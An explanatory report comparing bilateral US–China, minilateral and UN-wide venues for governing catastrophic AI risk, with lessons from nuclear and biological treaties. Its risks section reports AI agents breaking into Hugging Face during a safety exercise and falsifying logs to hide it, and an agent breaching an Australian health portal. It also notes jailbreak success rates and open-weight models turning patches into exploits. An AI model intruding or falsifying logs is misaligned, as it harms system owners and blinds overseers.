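# Bilateral and multilateral venues for governing advanced AI risk: lessons from nuclear and biological arms control

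## Two-party talks, small groups and treaties open to all

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and talks through which states try to manage cross-border dangers from artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic caused by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments have faced dangers of that size from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and each time they had to decide which governments needed to agree and in which forum. For AI, the options range from a private channel between the United States and China to a treaty that nearly two hundred states could join. People who share the same fears about AI disagree about which of these to try.

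Weapons treaties are a natural source of guidance for governing AI because the technologies they cover are also dual-use, with both civilian and harmful applications. A vaccine laboratory can also grow a pathogen for a weapon, and an AI model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for a thief. For this reason, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements, covering each one's purpose, powers, decision-making and response to violations. Five cases are too few to show which kind of venue works best, but they show what powers states have been willing to grant, and to whom.

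### The risks, and who builds the systems

One danger is misuse, in which a person, group or government uses an AI system to carry out an attack it could not otherwise have carried out. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists infrastructure hacking and help with building bioweapons among the concerns the United States and China share. The attacker need not live in a country that builds frontier AI. If a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are published, anyone with the right hardware can run it and no government can recall it.

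AI systems may also act outside human control. The main worry is agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision and may do so in ways nobody authorised. This has already happened on a small scale. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither episode came close to a catastrophe, but in the Australian case a system built by a company in one country got into another country's government records.

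The remaining worry is military escalation. Armed forces might give AI systems decisions that people have no time to check, or one state might mistake another's AI accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, sees no clear way for Beijing or Washington to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. In November 2026 the US and Chinese presidents touched on military use of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

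Private companies build nearly all frontier AI. The leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Officials disagree about the size of the gap. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Bessent, defending his government's export restrictions, said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, which make up much of the compute (hardware and processing time) needed to train and run AI systems. On either view, two governments have direct legal authority over most of the companies that matter today. This is the simplest argument for keeping talks small, though it could weaken if compute becomes cheaper or strong open-weight models spread.

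### What counts as bilateral, minilateral and multilateral

A bilateral venue involves two states, here mostly the United States and either China or the Soviet Union (later Russia). A multilateral venue is a forum or treaty open to all or most states.

A minilateral venue falls between the two. It is a small group of states chosen because they matter most to the problem. According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), the political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularized it. Naím wanted to bring together "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact", and he called the attempt to get nearly 200 countries to agree a fool's errand. The number needed depends on the problem. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers fits his definition, as does the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon states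 that are permanent members of the UN Security Council have discussed nuclear matters since 2010. But a small group does not guarantee a result. The P5 process has produced nothing tangible on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

These categories overlap in practice, because the states that write an agreement often differ from those that join it. Three governments wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty and then opened it to all states. Members of a large treaty can also delegate its daily business to a smaller body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has 178 member states, but Wasil and colleagues describe a governing board of 35, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 for states elected by the full membership. Under the Biological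 Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a breach may ask the UN Security Council to investigate, so a complaint under a treaty with almost universal membership goes to a body of fifteen states, five of which have a veto. It therefore seems more useful to ask who decides what at each stage than to ask only whether an agreement is multilateral.

### How states join, block and leave

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the treaty, which signals an intention to be bound. The state then ratifies it, which makes the commitment binding once the treaty is in force. Ratification normally follows domestic approval; in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms* explains that accession is possible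 only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, allows any state to accede at any time.

A treaty enters into force and becomes binding once the conditions in its text are met, typically a certain number of ratifications. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Two-party treaties can fail at this stage. The United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, but it never took effect. Leaders can avoid this procedure by making a political commitment, as the American and Chinese presidents did in September 2026 when they announced a direct line for serious AI incidents. Such a commitment can take effect immediately, but a later government can drop it just as quickly.

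Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. This matters far more among the 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than between two states, since neither of the two can bind the other anyway. NPT parties meet every five years to review the treaty, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the 2015 failure to an American objection, the 2022 failure to a Russian objection over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the May 2026 failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over language faulting Iran. In 2026 the conference president went through four drafts and did not submit the last one for a decision. The United States then proposed salvaging seven paragraphs on the review procedure by adopting them as a separate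 decision, but that also failed to reach consensus.

The harm from these deadlocks is easy to overstate, because a consensus rule blocks new decisions but leaves existing commitments in force. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards that the legal obligations under the treaty remain. Blocking new decisions is a serious defect mainly where the technology moves quickly and the rules need frequent revision, as is plainly the case with AI. Some open treaties can also be amended without unanimity. Amendments to the Biological Weapons Convention take effect once a majority of parties accept them, though only for the states that do.

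States can also leave a treaty. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes an almost identical clause in that treaty. In October 2026, for example, Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that Iran's parliament would take up withdrawal from the NPT. By late November members had drafted bills, but the foreign ministry said that the government had made no decision, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* ("Iran is ready to leave the NPT, parliament says").

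A state can stop complying with a treaty without withdrawing from it. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It promised to respect the numerical limits, but according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, it stopped carrying out the treaty's verification provisions, which each side used to gather and judge evidence of the other's compliance.

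A two-party agreement ends when either party leaves, but a larger one can survive a departure, at least on paper. After the United States, the most powerful party to the Iran deal, left in 2018, Russia, China and others continued to support it. Iran at first kept to the deal's terms, but it reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened, and the deal became much less effective as a restraint.

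### Four jobs a venue may do

A venue may exist to warn in a crisis, build a shared assessment of risk, limit what the leading powers do, or stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. These purposes call for different parties, so identifying a venue's purpose clarifies much of the argument over which venue to use.

Crisis warnings require speed and a known office at each end of the line. The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that work around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), Washington used this link on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that its heightened defences were not aimed at Russia. Such a channel needs only two parties, and limiting it to two helps keep information secret. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA that an AI incident channel would last only if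 it protected sensitive information. He also expects that each government will need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the governments will then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. The line that Washington and Beijing agreed in September is not known to have reached that stage. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent did not say whether the channel was working when he described the plans on 10 November. A line between two states would also exclude other affected governments, such as Australia's, whose health portal the OpenAI agent breached.

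A shared assessment of risk is a common view of what AI systems can do and how they might fail. States give nothing up by taking part, so adding more of them is relatively easy, and more states bring more evidence. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than twenty states, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of misuse and unintended behaviour. UN bodies on AI are now attempting something similar with a wider membership. But governments say less about their own accidents in front of a large audience. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the announcement of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which attempts a shared assessment between just those two states. McGuire thinks the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information that reduces suspicion without proving compliance.

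Limits on the leading powers are harder to agree on, because each side gives up something of military or economic value and wants proof that the other has done the same. The parties have to include every state whose forces or systems could upset the bargain, and that list can change. New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, had only two parties, the United States and Russia. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that American officials were by then citing the growth of China's arsenal as a reason to want something different, and that China's disarmament ambassador answered that his country would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. A US–Chinese limit on AI could run into a similar problem if developers elsewhere caught up. Even a two-party treaty looks distant for now. Kyle Chan of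 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Stopping the spread of a capability means persuading states that lack it to go without, and states that have it not to pass it on. This favours wide membership, since a single holdout can become a supplier or a refuge. It also means offering something in return. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the states that have them promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. But if only a few states make an essential ingredient, they can partly limit the spread by themselves. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement try to do this by coordinating export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement too works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues relay the accusation that Russia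 has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. Whether a suppliers' group would work for AI depends on where the bottleneck lies. Advanced chips suit such a group because very few producers make them, but a published model is a file that anyone can copy.

The same two states can succeed at one of these jobs while failing at another. The United States and Russia let their last limits on strategic weapons lapse in February 2026, but the European Council on Foreign Relations notes that they still carry out Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of certain missile launches. Disputes over where to negotiate about AI may therefore reflect disagreement about which job is most urgent. Talks between two governments are a good starting point for someone who mainly fears an accidental war, but someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has much less reason to stop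 there.

### The agreements in outline

The table sets out the six agreements that recur in the chapters on arms control. On-site inspection means a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a declared or suspected facility. National technical means are the satellites and sensors a state uses to watch another state from outside. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

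| Agreement and subject | Signed / in force | Type of venue | Verification | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests anywhere but underground) | 1963 / 1963 | Multilateral; three states wrote it | No inspections; national technical means only | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1968 / 1970 | Multilateral | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons; no check on disarmament | In force; 191 parties |
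| Biological Weapons Convention (development, production and possession) | 1972 / 1975 | Multilateral | None | In force; 189 parties, by UNODA's count |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range) | 1987 / 1988 | Bilateral | On-site inspection and national technical means | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (development, production, possession and use) | 1993 / 1997 | Multilateral | On-site inspection by a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | In force; 193 parties |
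| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear forces) | 2010 / 2011 | Bilateral | On-site inspection, data exchange and national technical means; no inspections after a pandemic pause in 2020 | Expired 5 February 2026; no successor, and no talks on one, according to the Arms Control Association |

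## The case for a United States–China agreement first

People who want the United States and China to negotiate about AI first generally see those talks as a step towards wider negotiations. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They thought this gave the two governments "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous uses. They asked President Biden and President Xi to meet privately and explain how each personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting danger. A group of American and Chinese scientists would help prepare the next round.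 Formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI programmes would come later, along with an international agency comparable to the IAEA.

Kissinger and Allison drew on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other states and feared that terrorists might get a weapon on either side's territory. So the two countries told each other how they secured their arsenals, while competing over almost everything else.

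In 1946 the United States proposed a UN authority that would be the only body allowed to own atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison think that recent calls for a six-month pause in AI development, or for a global body to control AI, repeat this mistake, because leading states would have to subordinate their sovereignty. The comparison fits a global controlling body better than a pause, because two governments could agree on a pause between themselves, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

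Neither man wanted to copy nuclear treaties. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear work. Inspectors can count warheads, but outsiders can barely observe how someone uses software. AI also develops too fast for negotiations that take decades. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, lists similar differences in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He adds that arms control dealt mainly with states threatening other states, while AI also brings threats from terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. He treats these differences as a reason to start talking sooner.

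### What the advocates propose

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 vary widely in ambition. The boldest is OpenSeek, a joint US–Chinese laboratory described in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would build one base model and tune a separate version for each country.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) call for an "AI deal" in which the United States and China could each check the other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of compute. They think the two countries share an interest in the most extreme cases, since neither gains if humans lose control of AI, but disagree about everything else, where they are competing to get ahead.

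Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, suggest several smaller steps the two countries could take. They wrote at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, when the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue talks with China. Their first option is an official dialogue on military AI, building on the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also suggest putting AI at the top of the agenda for a leaders' summit, which could produce symbolic announcements or lead to further talks.

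More engineers and scientists could also join unofficial talks, known as Track 2 when only private citizens take part and Track 1.5 when officials join them. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight such US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, only two of them specifically about frontier AI safety. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military. If US–China relations become too bad for any of this, the United States could work with Britain and Japan instead.

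By 2026 several advocates were asking mainly for an exchange of safety methods. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two countries to discuss how to look for dangers in a model without revealing what they find. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do it better. He considers binding agreements with strong enforcement probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty either, but it urged the two governments to use their September 2026 meeting to start discussing how to slow AI development.

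### Why two parties might succeed where many fail

The case for starting with a US–China agreement begins with the two countries' combined share of the world's AI compute. According to Foreign Affairs, US firms control roughly 70 per cent and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, so an agreement between the two governments could reach about four-fifths of it. But the rest of the world holds about 20 per cent, twice China's share. The reason to choose China as the second party is therefore less its hardware than its engineers and models. Brundage and Werner observe that Chinese developers tend to match the best American systems some months later, even with far fewer chips.

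Two governments that deal with each other on many issues can also offer concessions on one in return for concessions on another. The political scientist Kenneth Oye calls this issue linkage. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), he explains that a state tempted to cheat on a one-off bargain may hold back if it would lose something in a continuing relationship, such as trade. Brundage and Werner think this suits President Trump, who prefers deals based on shared interests to alliances based on shared values.

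Sheehan disagrees. He says American officials should walk away if China offers more safety work only in return for looser controls on chip exports, because a government that does safety work as a grudging concession will do it badly. Both positions seem right about different kinds of commitment. A government can trade concessions for a limit on something countable, such as the size of a computing cluster, whatever the other side's reasons for agreeing. Trading them for careful testing wouldn't be useful, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether the testing was careful or just for show.

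Confidentiality is also easier to maintain between two countries. Some safety knowledge can be used to make a model more dangerous, and Sheehan admits that testing for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Knight and Singer would decide what to share by subject. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, while keeping specific tactics secret. They could compare filters placed around a finished model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

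The usual precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks to make itself safer, and warns against advancing Chinese AI capabilities through similar cooperation. A lock is less risky to share than most AI safety research, though, because it does not make the bomb more powerful.

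The theory of small numbers matters most for retaliation. Oye starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both cheat than when both comply. It is rational to cheat if the players meet only once, but players who expect to meet again can use tit-for-tat, complying as long as the other side complies and cheating in response each time it cheats.

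Suppose, for illustration, that each government gets 3 points a year from mutual restraint and 1 from an open race, while a government that races secretly as the other holds back gets 5. The cheat gains 2 points a year over mutual restraint until the other side notices. If the other side then races for good, the cheat loses 2 points in every later year. If detection takes one year, restraint is the better choice for any government that values each year's points at least half as much as the previous year's. If detection takes three years, that threshold rises to about four-fifths. Restraint therefore requires much more patience when detection is slow, and few people describe the governments in the AI race as patient.

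The threat of retaliation weakens as the number of states grows. If twenty states have agreed to hold back and one cheats, a state that responds by racing also hurts the eighteen that kept their word, and they may start racing too. Oye adds that larger groups have more trouble finding terms that suit everyone, and that each new member raises the chance of including a government that cares little about the future or can't tell whether others are cheating. He contrasts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of July 1914, which involved a whole system of alliances.

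Large groups can overcome some of these difficulties by building institutions. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries restricted exports to the Soviet Union. Its members agreed on a list of prohibited goods, so each knew what counted as cheating and didn't need to retaliate over anything else. But states must already cooperate a good deal to create such an institution.

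Finally, no third state can block a two-party deal. According to Sullivan, Russia had opposed language in multilateral bodies similar to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and AI, but the United States and China adopted their statement without Russia. Two parties can therefore avoid a veto, but these two still took more than a year to agree on a principle that hardly anyone disputes. Sullivan suspects that Russia mattered even though it was not part of the talks, because China would be seen to differ from its partner if it agreed with the United States.

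### Objections and replies

A deal between two rivals might benefit them at everyone else's expense. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, traces this worry to the United States itself, which opposed bilateral arrangements after 1945 because it believed they gave the powerful leverage over the weak and made conflict more likely. Kissinger and Allison's own history gives some grounds for the worry, since they call the two nuclear superpowers "duopolists" with a common interest in keeping the bomb from others.

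Advocates reply that the first agreement would be narrow and that others would join later. Knight and Singer would limit it to severe dangers that plainly threaten both countries, and would build on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with contributors from many countries. Singer (2026), writing separately, concedes that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, need action everywhere, but he thinks the two powers have to lay the foundation for that wider effort.

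This is a reasonable answer about the content of an agreement but a weaker one about who decides it, since other states would join after the two powers had set the terms. Oye warns that excluded states may try to undermine a small agreement, although they may also push to enlarge it.

China's own position weakens the reply. Camp and Bachman find that Chinese policy papers repeatedly name the United Nations as the main venue for governing AI and call for a larger role for developing countries. They think Beijing probably wants to stop Washington from controlling global safety standards. A government with that aim may talk to the Americans in private but be unwilling to write the rules with them alone. Camp and Bachman also credit multilateral meetings with preparing the way for the bilateral ones. China's signature on the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit was an early sign that it would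 discuss safety at all, so the talks may not have begun in the order that "bilateral first" implies.

Critics also worry that disputes over Taiwan or chip exports would disrupt AI talks. Knight and Singer want narrow, stable talks kept separate from the rest of the relationship. They would involve researchers close to, but not part of, the Chinese government, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Britain could talk to both sides when tensions rise. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren look to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a long-running channel between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

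Advocates of insulating the talks seldom mention that doing so gives up issue linkage, one of the advantages of having only two parties. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), published in the same collection as Oye's work, notes that bargaining on one issue can help or hinder bargaining on another, and argues that the success of reciprocity depends partly on those links. One possible solution is to hold two sets of talks, with engineers discussing tests on a fixed schedule while political leaders bargain over limits. A crisis over Taiwan would probably still stop the leaders' talks, which are the ones that could produce a binding agreement.

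The remaining objection is that an agreement between two countries can miss a third developer. Advocates answer that cooperation between the two would make such a developer easier to deal with. An article on the website China-US Focus proposes that both governments jointly track dangerous AI agents made by malicious non-state groups. A 2026 analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies institute in Beijing, identifies misuse by such groups as perhaps the most promising starting point for the renewed dialogue. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the May 2026 summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors.

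Starting with these two countries makes sense even if the fear is misuse elsewhere, because many of the models that a terrorist could use would come from them. Knight and Singer cite US government research on R1-0528, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in 2025. When researchers used standard methods of bypassing safety controls, the model gave harmful responses 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for comparable American systems. Better safeguards in China would therefore protect people in many other countries, as long as users could not easily remove them.

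The answer works less well against a capable company or government in a third country, where neither Washington nor Beijing has authority. Oye gives the example of an embargo, which a single outside supplier can defeat. Brundage and Werner accept that frontier systems become easier for others to copy as the two leading countries advance, so the problem is likely to grow.

### What would have to be true

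A binding agreement would depend on the United States and China staying far enough ahead of other states, for long enough, that limits on their own developers cover most of the danger. The lead could be temporary if other states joined in time. Kissinger and Allison's claim of a "narrow window" is about this lead, and nobody can say with much confidence how long it will last.

Both governments would also have to expect to go on dealing with each other. Tit-for-tat does not deter a government that believes it is about to win outright, because it does not fear future retaliation. Brundage and Werner argue against that belief because they think export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, so the United States will not have such systems to itself. A 2026 article in Foreign Affairs similarly argued that, in the wider rivalry, each side can hurt the other but cannot make it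 strategically irrelevant. If leaders in either country come to think that the first superintelligent system would settle the contest, the argument from reciprocity fails, even if they are wrong.

Each side would need to detect cheating soon enough to respond, and would need control over the people doing the work. Oye treats control as a problem even for governments with their own arms programmes, because weapons makers resist the cancellations that a bargain requires. The problem is likely to be worse in AI, where the US government would have to restrain several private companies that are racing one another.

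Sheehan's version needs much less because each country would be acting for its own safety, so neither would have to trust the other or catch it cheating. American officials would only have to judge from the quality of the conversation whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. He accepts that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

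## The case for forums open to all states

An agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent, so a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates could continue as before. Supporters of forums open to all states base two different arguments on this limit.

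The argument from legitimacy is that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in how much of it governments allow. The argument from coverage is that a rule will fail if it leaves out places where the danger can arise. An agreement can satisfy one and not the other. If only American and Chinese laboratories could cause a disaster, a strict deal between the two countries would cover every source of danger but give everyone else no say. Conversely, 190 governments could vote for a rule that the few developers able to cause a disaster ignore.

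### A say for those who bear the risk

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes both arguments. Its experts counted which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. The UN warned in its press release that most people might have to live with AI's effects "without their having any say".

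Membership in these initiatives is a rough guide to influence. Endorsing a set of principles gives a government little control over OpenAI, and China has far more power over frontier AI than Italy does but is not among the seven countries that joined every initiative. But the experts also found that the major initiatives paid little attention to subjects that matter more to the absent regions, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict.

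The legitimacy argument is strongest on how much risk is acceptable. Two governments might decide that a small yearly chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster growth and a military advantage. Their citizens would get most of the benefit, while a farmer in Bolivia would face the same chance of dying for much less in return. She would have grounds to complain even if both governments had estimated the risk correctly and policed their companies perfectly.

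It is less clear what she is owed. A right to be heard is weaker than a vote, which is weaker than a veto. Many governments also represent their people badly, so a seat for every state would not give every person a voice. The argument seems to justify real consultation, and perhaps compensation for harm, more readily than letting any state block a safety rule.

Excluding other states can also create a practical problem, because states resist rules that look designed to keep them behind. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for a UN atomic authority because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz adds that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a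 criticism also made of the nuclear regime. But Boudreaux and colleagues also think that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though open to all states, became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

China has made the legitimacy argument its official position. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), like earlier Chinese policy papers, describes the UN as "the main channel" for digital governance. It supports the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and offers developing countries joint laboratories, training and help with infrastructure. Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. That point covers risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, and sharing information about threats, but sets no limit on what developers may build and provides for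 no inspections. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a follow-up plan that covers eight areas, including better access to data and computing power.

China's plan, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, offers technology without requiring a promise of restraint in return. It could usefully bring many governments into a forum, but it does not yet specify what they would have to give up.

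The United States has moved away from multilateral AI governance. Camp and Bachman took Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a sign that the Trump administration might prefer to abandon it. A UN process can continue without American support, but it would lack the country whose companies control most of the world's AI compute.

### Whether gaps would defeat the rule

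The advisory body argues that a firm prohibition on some kind of AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, could be enforced only if the whole world accepted it and someone monitored compliance. Otherwise, countries could attract developers by setting looser rules.

Some gaps pose little danger, though. A country with few chips and few AI engineers cannot host frontier training, whatever its laws allow. The advisory body partly concedes this, noting that the cost of a given AI system falls over time while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. The newest systems may therefore stay with a handful of companies even as older capabilities reach nearly everyone. How much a gap matters depends on how quickly those capabilities spread.

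In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind, using an index that combines the results of many capability tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the earlier model's. A similar study in October 2025 put the average at three months.

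The true gap may be wider. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and the index excludes models without enough public results.

Averages across many skills are also a poor guide to any one danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The best open-weight model in the study, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months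 before it. In 2025 AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

The gap may not be closing. AISI warned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the delay in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Later that month its researchers reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The two organisations' figures come from different tests, so they do not show a trend, but by any of them governments have less than a year.

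The hardware needed to run these models is also becoming easier to get. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Controls on large data centres could slow the training of new systems while doing little to stop people from running old ones.

This is good evidence that dangerous capabilities will spread, but weaker evidence that only a worldwide treaty could address the problem. Both open-weight models in AISI's study came from Chinese companies, which the Chinese government can stop from publishing models. Once a model is published, as AISI points out, anyone can remove its safeguards. A wider agreement would matter more at that stage, because companies in any country can rent out access to the model and only their own governments can require them to screen customers.

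Both of China's plans promote open-source development, which helps poorer countries use AI without depending on American companies. But open-source development also causes much of the spread of AI that makes a two-party agreement look inadequate.

A rule can also have gaps in what it covers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open-source ones. A treaty with 190 parties could easily have the same gap.

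### The countries that make the chips

Neither the United States nor China can produce the most advanced AI chips alone. Printing the finest circuit patterns onto silicon requires extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that use it. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs.

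ASML and TSMC expect to keep working together for years. ASML (2026) announced in September that the two companies would lead an industry effort to introduce larger masks for the newest lithography machines. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033. A rival could emerge before then, but for now an agreement that limits AI by limiting chips needs the cooperation of the Dutch government and Taiwan.

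This counts against a purely two-party deal, though American pressure on both suppliers might substitute for their consent. It is a poor argument for a forum of all states, because most states make nothing essential to the chip industry. A UN treaty would also face the difficulty that Taiwan is not a UN member and Beijing opposes its taking part as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory. An AI agreement that relied on chips would need a similar arrangement, and China would have to accept it.

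### An invented example

The choice of venue depends on where the risk lies, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If an agreement between two states cuts the risk from two of these developers to 0.1 per cent each, the total falls only to about 7.9 per cent.

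Now suppose that two leading developers have a 4 per cent chance each and the other eight have 0.1 per cent each. The total starts at about 8.6 per cent, slightly lower than before. If the agreement cuts the leaders' risk to 0.4 per cent each, the total falls to about 1.6 per cent.

| Invented case | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after two developers cut theirs by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers at 1% each | 9.6% | 7.9% |
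| Two at 4% each, eight at 0.1% each | 8.6% | 1.6% |

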